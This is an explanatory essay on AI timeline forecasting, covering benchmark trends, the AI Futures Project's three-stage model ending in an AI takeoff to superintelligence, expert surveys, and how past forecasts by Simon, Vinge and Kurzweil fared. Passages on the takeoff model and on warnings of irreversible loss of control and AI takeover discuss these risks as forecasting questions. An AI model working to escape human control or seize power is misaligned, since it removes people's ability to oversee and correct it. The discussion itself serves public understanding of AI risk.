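Progress seems less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the models' actual results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

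The time horizon can grow exponentially while the index rises at a steady rate. By a rule of thumb that Naam cites, five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. A rise of 14 points a year then doubles the horizon about every 4.3 months, and a rise of 16.4 points about every 3.7 months. The two measures describe much the same progress on different scales, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the same rule applied to Anthropic's own index, which METR estimates is rising by 29 points a year, the horizon would double about every two months.

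A straight line on the index also does not prove that progress is constant in any deeper sense, because an index point, unlike an hour of work, has no natural size. Combining the tests differently could bend the line up or down.

Scores on individual tests have risen much more suddenly. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch declared the test saturated. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best system scored 0.5% in March 2026 and Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI software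 that managed its working memory, so the result also depends on the tools used with a model.

Scores can jump like this without a jump in ability. Suppose that the odds of solving a problem double every month, starting from a score of 1%. The score is 14% after four months, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. Someone who looked only at the scores would see little progress at first, then a breakthrough, and finally a plateau, although the odds improved at the same rate throughout. Saturation is therefore little help in judging whether AI is accelerating, but it does show that a low score on a new test is weak evidence that AI will still struggle with it a year later.

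In November 2026, attention moved from tests to open problems. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Google has also announced proofs.

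Zvi treats the result as established, but a commentator's newsletter is not an independent check, so for now it is best to treat the proof as a claim. Lean makes such a check far easier than usual. If the program accepts the proof, mathematicians only have to confirm that the few lines stating the theorem express the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no hidden assumptions, rather than read all 76,000 lines. If the proof holds, AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. But it would be little evidence of how well AI does work that a computer cannot check, such as choosing research directions or running a laboratory.

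### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with the *AI Futures Model*, a single three-stage model.

The opening stage ends with the automated coder, an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The model originally extended METR's trend until the time horizon reached a length assumed to be sufficient for this. It plotted the trend against effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for software efficiency. The trend can bend downwards if chips, money or researchers become scarce, or upwards as AI speeds up its own development.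 It can also bend upwards because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite time horizon.

In the next stage, the AI improves its research taste, which in this model also covers learning from experiments. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher and makes the rest of the staff unnecessary. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding helps. A shortage of compute for experiments would limit that help.

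The model then simulates the takeoff, in which AI improves itself without human researchers. An AI counts as superintelligent here if its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better research taste alone accelerates progress if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is another form of the comparison between λ and β. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies out until more compute is available. In December 2025, co-author Eli Lifland put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30% in under a year and 60% in under three years.

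Running the model many times with different parameter values produces a range of dates. The paper acknowledges that data support only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The forecasts in *AI 2027* were first revised to later dates and then, during 2026, to earlier ones. The table lists each forecast with its milestone, because a date for an automated coder cannot be compared directly with one for a superhuman researcher.

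| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029, Lifland's mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028, and Lifland's has moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
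| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it likely in 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, but that he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. He attributed the change mainly to colleagues' argument about the gaps between passing benchmarks and automating real work. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later corrected news articles that had exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with newer medians.

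In December 2025, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They write that this change affected their views more than any new data did, including observations like Greenblatt's in August that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before and had brought no very large jumps. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

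In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier, and this time new evidence mattered more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's larger set of tasks and strong results from three new models. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years at 80% success to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation at four months per doubling, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so it may account for roughly a third of his shift of a year and a half.

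Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast slightly earlier in August 2026. They had become uneasy about time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore adds two other starting points, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI). It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

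All three methods gave similar dates, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors chose the uncertain parameters themselves and admit that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. From August on, their dates also rest on a new assumption, that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Actual progress so far had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

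Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on the project's site on 10 November 2026). Their most important reason is METR's report on Anthropic. They estimate that AI caused a 1.7-fold acceleration, based on METR's finding that the pace had doubled, with 80% of the extra speed due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November.

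This is new evidence, but it comes from a single company, and outsiders cannot examine most of it. METR's plausible range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would multiply the old pace by 1.24 to 2.6. The headline estimate uses a point near the lower middle of METR's range.

They then applied several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. Most of these calculations use information from Anthropic, so a mistake about that company could affect them all. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration. Such runs were rare, so the forecast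 depends on unusual results from a model that had just failed to predict the present. The forecasters acknowledge that they published quickly and do not yet know why the model was wrong.

Zvi reviewed the forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and thinks small changes in the rate of an exponential process can move the predicted dates a lot. He also points out that AI companies had been reporting faster research for months, so forecasters who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so earlier. His judgement seems more reasonable than the forecast's confidence, given how often the predicted dates have moved.

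### From test results to everyday life

Extrapolation works best over short periods. If the time horizon has doubled every few months for three years, another two or three doublings are a sensible guess, unless there is a specific reason to expect a change. The data don't support a similar guess about the 20th doubling, because a trend can end without warning. The AI Futures Project gives an example of the risk. In late 2025, the revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would pass $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method a little weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

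Their model's translation of AI research ability into general ability, which they call "very rough", is also its least developed part.

A test from November 2026 shows that the current ability of AI agents is uneven across professions. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, tested agents on long, realistic tasks in 11 fields. In the finance tasks, for example, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered the results in three fields, so the 12% partly reflects what the companies allow their models to do.

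Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per attempt, or roughly $430 for each task it completed. That could be cheaper than a day of a specialist's time, but someone still has to find the one answer in eight that is right. In law or finance, this may take nearly as long as doing the work. The score could rise quickly, as it has on other tests, and checking would then take less time. Even then, a law firm would have to decide who is liable for a mistake, a court would have to accept the filing, and clients would have to trust the work. Time horizons don't measure any of these steps, and a faster model would not necessarily shorten them.

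## Surveys of experts and forecasting platforms

Forecasts built on test results come from a few small groups that use much the same data. Surveys collect the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, who can also allow for obstacles that tests do not measure. In the largest survey series, AI researchers now give machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2042, but the date for the same chance is 2098 when the question is about every job.

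### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the series since 2016. It invites people who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

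The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore tasks for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and must judge feasibility rather than adoption. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Other respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every job.

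| Fieldwork | Respondents in the whole survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly moved before 2022. It was 2061 in the first survey in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, gave 2060 for a slightly easier definition ("every or almost every task"). The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers. The surveyed researchers apparently changed their minds because of what they had seen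 AI do, so their forecasts can become outdated quickly.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each set of answers and averages the curves to get the 50% dates, which are therefore not medians of the respondents' own dates. If three people put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, although two of the three think machines will probably need longer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

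### Every task and every job

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so it is unlikely that more cautious people happened to get the question about jobs.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they discuss several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about jobs follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that machines will be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Respondents may also picture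 physical work only when they think about jobs. Or they may estimate when employers will use the machines, despite instructions not to.

In 2023, respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated. Since then, AI has advanced fastest in these fields. Perhaps researchers know the difficulties of their own work best and underestimate those of other people's work.

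Even the format of a question has a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts asks half the respondents in which year the chance of a milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the others for the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the 50% date for machines being able to do every task was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives both equal weight. The formats have stayed the same between rounds, so the move towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than any single date.

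### Who answered, and when

With a response rate of 10% or 15%, the people who reply could differ from those who do not. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are not worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the series, replies to such doubts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

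This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the results on risk. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because a researcher can expect rapid progress without being worried about it. The bias that AI Impacts could measure mostly pushes the survey's dates later. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These staff see the strongest systems first but also have a financial stake in them.

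The age of the data is a more serious weakness. AI Impacts asked its latest questions 21 months before it published the answers, and before nearly all the test results of 2025 and 2026. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Claude and a mathematician claim to have proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If researchers reacted to the past two years as they did to ChatGPT, they would now give earlier dates.

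### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A more recent survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

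The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do two things:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
2. It does so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, and their median year is 2047.

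News reports tend to quote only the year, but the 2050 estimate assumes that AGI comes this century. An expert who sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100, puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel as a whole therefore seems to consider AGI by 2050 somewhat less likely than not.

This 40% is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. If it does come before 2100, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 30%, 90% and 50%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 28.5%, 72% and 25% for AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 28.5%. Multiplying the medians gives the right answer if the experts rank in the same order on both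 questions. To get the true figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

The wording may also make the predicted date later. Panel members have to predict when most of their colleagues will agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 and ten years of argument about it should answer 2045. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report after a forum writer called titotal found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind. A footnote to the 2026 results also describes a higher standard, in which AI has to beat the best human performance on most non-physical work. Experts who had that standard in mind would give later dates.

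Panel members disagree widely. In an early round that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

Their forecasts for software already look slow. The median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from there, so even if each doubling took seven months, AI would reach it in early 2027. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late, but only a weak one, because AGI as the institute defines it has to master every desk-based profession, not just programming.

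### Metaculus and a newer poll

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record of accuracy. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median forecast of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The second question has harder conditions, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Neither question requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every desk-based occupation, so the 2032 date does not directly contradict the panel's 2050.

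The forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and those who find AGI implausible may skip this one. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but a reward that arrives in 2032 or later is a weak incentive today.

The newest poll of researchers is much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% of the respondents thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible.

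These dates are far earlier than those the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave, but the definition is also much looser. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the true share who believe AGI already exists could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. The answers are also hard to reconcile. About two thirds of respondents thought AGI already existed or would within five years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have believed both, even though people can rarely predict when a breakthrough will come.

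### Individual forecasts

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 50% chance that it would then take less than ten years until AI actually does half of all knowledge work. He notes that the personal computer took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where it was useful. In his view, AGI could easily arrive in the 2030s while most offices still employ people well into the 2040s.

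The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give earlier dates for human-level AI, between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is a weaker claim than saying that an intelligence explosion has begun. Early dates help such companies attract investors and staff, though Amodei was arguing for a slower pace, which does not obviously serve that interest.

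Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has no company to promote. According to gcoleman86's *The Cracks Start in 2027*, he used to think human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away but now says 5 to 20. Hinton first gave the shorter range in 2023, which would mean 2028 to 2043. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, which points to the mid-2030s. Karpathy has a reputation as a sceptic, but his date is about 15 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median.

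Other sceptics mostly dispute current methods or claims about existing systems, rather than forecast dates. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). Even if he is right, human-level AI could still arrive soon by another route. In the same month, Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

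The most alarming statements of 2026 also differ from ordinary date forecasts. Chivers (2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he spoke of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones quotes this alongside Ajeya Cotra's remark that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

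Christiano was describing a danger likely enough to act on, and that probability may be well below 50%. Cotra was describing what follows if a trend continues. Neither statement is a median, so they are not directly comparable to the median forecasts of 2042 and 2050. thezvi also points out that people use "timelines" to mean the time until AI has a particular ability, until it has taken over AI research, or until people can no longer change course. These events could be years apart.

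These warnings are also not independent of one another, because many followed METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Even people who fear an AI takeover usually think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

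### From AGI to a singularity

Nearly all these dates are for human-level AI, not for an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts has asked directly about an explosion since its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents read the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years, and they judge how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "about even" (41% to 60%).

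Two further questions concern the period after machines can do every task. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years later and 80% after 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. These answers have hardly changed since 2016, even though the forecast date for machines that can do every task has moved much earlier, evidently because of ChatGPT.

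These answers can be combined into a rough estimate. If machines have a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2042, and explosive progress then has a 20% chance of following within two years, the chance of both by 2044 is about 10%. If explosive progress has an 80% chance of following within 30 years, the chance of both by 2072 is about 40%. This estimate only indicates the scale, because it multiplies answers from different people and survey rounds and leaves out machines that arrive after 2042. Researchers can think human-level machines are about as likely as not by the early 2040s and still consider an explosion by then unlikely.

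The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be, using a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave level 10 an 8.5% chance. Level 10 is the closest the panel comes to a forecast of a singularity, but the scale measures how much a technology changes the world, not how fast. Agriculture is at level 9 even though its effects took thousands of years.

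Twenty to 30 years from now is 2046 to 2056. Linear interpolation between the panel's published dates, adjusted for the 80%, gives a chance of AGI of about a third by 2046 and just under half by 2056. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task falls before this period, and its date for every job falls more than 40 years after it.

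## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2042 or 2050, but people have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known early forecasts set dates that were much too early. In recent years, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests.

### Simon and Vinge

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It saved the company millions of dollars but was useless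 outside one range of products. No machine of the time could hold an ordinary conversation or tidy an unfamiliar room. Machines still cannot do what Simon predicted, 41 years after his deadline. Robots cannot do most manual jobs, and in SemiAnalysis' test of November 2026 the best AI agent completed 12% of the long professional tasks.

Simon had been more specific in 1958, when he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Each achievement took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted.

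The thirty years Vinge gave in 1993 ended in 2023. The strongest public AI system of that year, GPT-4, could write essays and short programs, but it succeeded only half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes, which is far from superhuman intelligence. Vinge had predicted only the "technological means" to create such intelligence, so a defender could argue that the chips and neural networks of 2023 were already sufficient. Nobody can test that until someone builds a superhuman system, and the human era has not ended. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not passed yet.

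### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made far more forecasts than Simon or Vinge, and many of his included numbers. He based them on his "law of accelerating returns", which he described in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and in a 2001 essay. He saw technology as a continuation of evolution and argued that progress keeps speeding up because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In his account, when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

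Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the 21st century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One gets his figure by letting each decade run at the speed it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. The bigger problem is that nobody can check either number, because there is no unit for measuring the progress of technology as a whole.

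Computing power per dollar is easier to check. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, the capacity of one human brain in 2019 and that of a thousand brains in 2029. The table compares these forecasts with graphics cards, the cheapest source of raw computing power for most of the period.

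| Year | Kurzweil's projection for $1,000, per second | What a graphics card offered, per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10^12 | 2.7 × 10^12 for $379 (Radeon HD 5870) | Met |
| 2019 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^13 for $999 (GeForce RTX 2080 Ti) | About 1,500 times too high |
| 2029 | 2 × 10^19 | 5.6 × 10^13 for $999 (GeForce RTX 5080, January 2025) | About 360,000 times too high, with four years left |

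The result depends partly on what counts as a calculation. A PC's main processor reached only about a tenth of the 2009 target. The RTX 5080 can do 1.8 × 10^15 calculations per second at the very coarse precision that is good enough for running AI models. Even that is only an eleventh of what Kurzweil expected for 2019, six years before the card's release, and adjusting for inflation would not quite halve the gap.

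Kurzweil projected that computing power per dollar would grow 20,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, which would have required it to double every 8.4 months. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that it doubled about every two and a half years for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow about 16-fold in ten years.

This affects the 2045 forecast, because Kurzweil derived that date from the hardware curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the computing power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second and calculated that a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much in 2045. If prices instead keep falling at the rate that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, $1,000 will buy 256 times as much computing power in 2045 as in 2025. A trillion dollars would then buy about a seventh of the computing power of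 all human brains by the standard measure, or nearly five times that power if coarse calculations count.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed by a wide margin, but AI advanced anyway because of two developments his curve did not include. Companies spent billions of dollars on computers instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine to become powerful enough, and researchers found algorithms that needed far less computing power for the same result.

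### Who graded Kurzweil's predictions

In his 2010 report *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil rated his predictions for 2009 as 86% correct. Others have rated them much lower. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book containing these predictions as one of five case studies. Stuart Armstrong had recruited volunteers to judge the predictions, and in 2020 he repeated the exercise with those for 2019.

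| Who graded | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct, 3 wrong |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | About as many right as wrong |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | More than half clearly false |

Vague wording accounts for much of the difference between the two scores for 2009. For example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He later defended this by pointing to phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to runners' sleeves. A stricter reader would say that a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the shirt. "Commonly" could also mean a tenth of the population or nearly everyone.

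The treatment of half-true predictions also has a large effect on the score. If four out of ten predictions are true, four are half true and two are false, the score is 80% when half-true predictions count as correct, 60% when they earn half a point and 40% when they count as wrong. None of these scores reflects how hard the predictions were. A forecast that computers will get smaller deserves less credit than one that describes a product nobody else has thought of yet.

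An even split between right and wrong is respectable for detailed forecasts ten years ahead. The predictions for 2019 did much worse, although Kurzweil had expected his trends to grow stronger over time. He wrote that keyboards would be rare by then and paper documents seldom used. He was more reliable about the direction of change than about its timing, and some of his misses were only early. For example, he expected people to form relationships with automated personalities by 2019, and millions have done so since chatbots improved in the early 2020s.

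### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil forecast that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In the narrow version of this forecast, a computer will pass the Turing test by then. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human.

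AI systems have already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test gives an expert many more chances to find a weakness, such as the machine misremembering what it said earlier. But AI systems have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, and Kurzweil now looks more likely than Kapor to win their bet.

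The broad version, that AI will match people at most cognitive work, is much less certain. The 2029 date, which looked eccentric in 1999, now falls between the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher and the Metaculus median for a general AI system. AI systems write most of the code at one leading company, but they still fail at most long professional tasks, and people direct the research. Three more years of progress at the present pace could change that, so 2029 is possible. Even if the date turned out to be right, it would not confirm the law of accelerating returns and would be little evidence for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, because the cheap hardware from which he derived the 2029 date has not arrived.

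### A study of 95 predictions

A few famous forecasts could be unrepresentative, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the collection by searching the literature from 1950 onward.

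Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he used its midpoint. If a forecast gave a year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, he used that year, and if it came from a group, he used the median answer. He left the date unchanged when the forecaster had described a system somewhat below or above human level. These rules made the predictions comparable but removed information about how unsure the forecasters were. For example, a forecast of "between 2020 and 2080" was recorded as 2050.

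The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but the waiting times clustered. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. If the waiting times had been spread evenly over 50 years, only 19 would have fallen in that range. One explanation is that about 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but late enough that nobody will hold the researcher to the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence of a preference, and there is no natural reason to expect an even spread. Still, the popular claim of a singularity within 20 to 30 years partly overlaps with the range that forecasters have favoured for decades.

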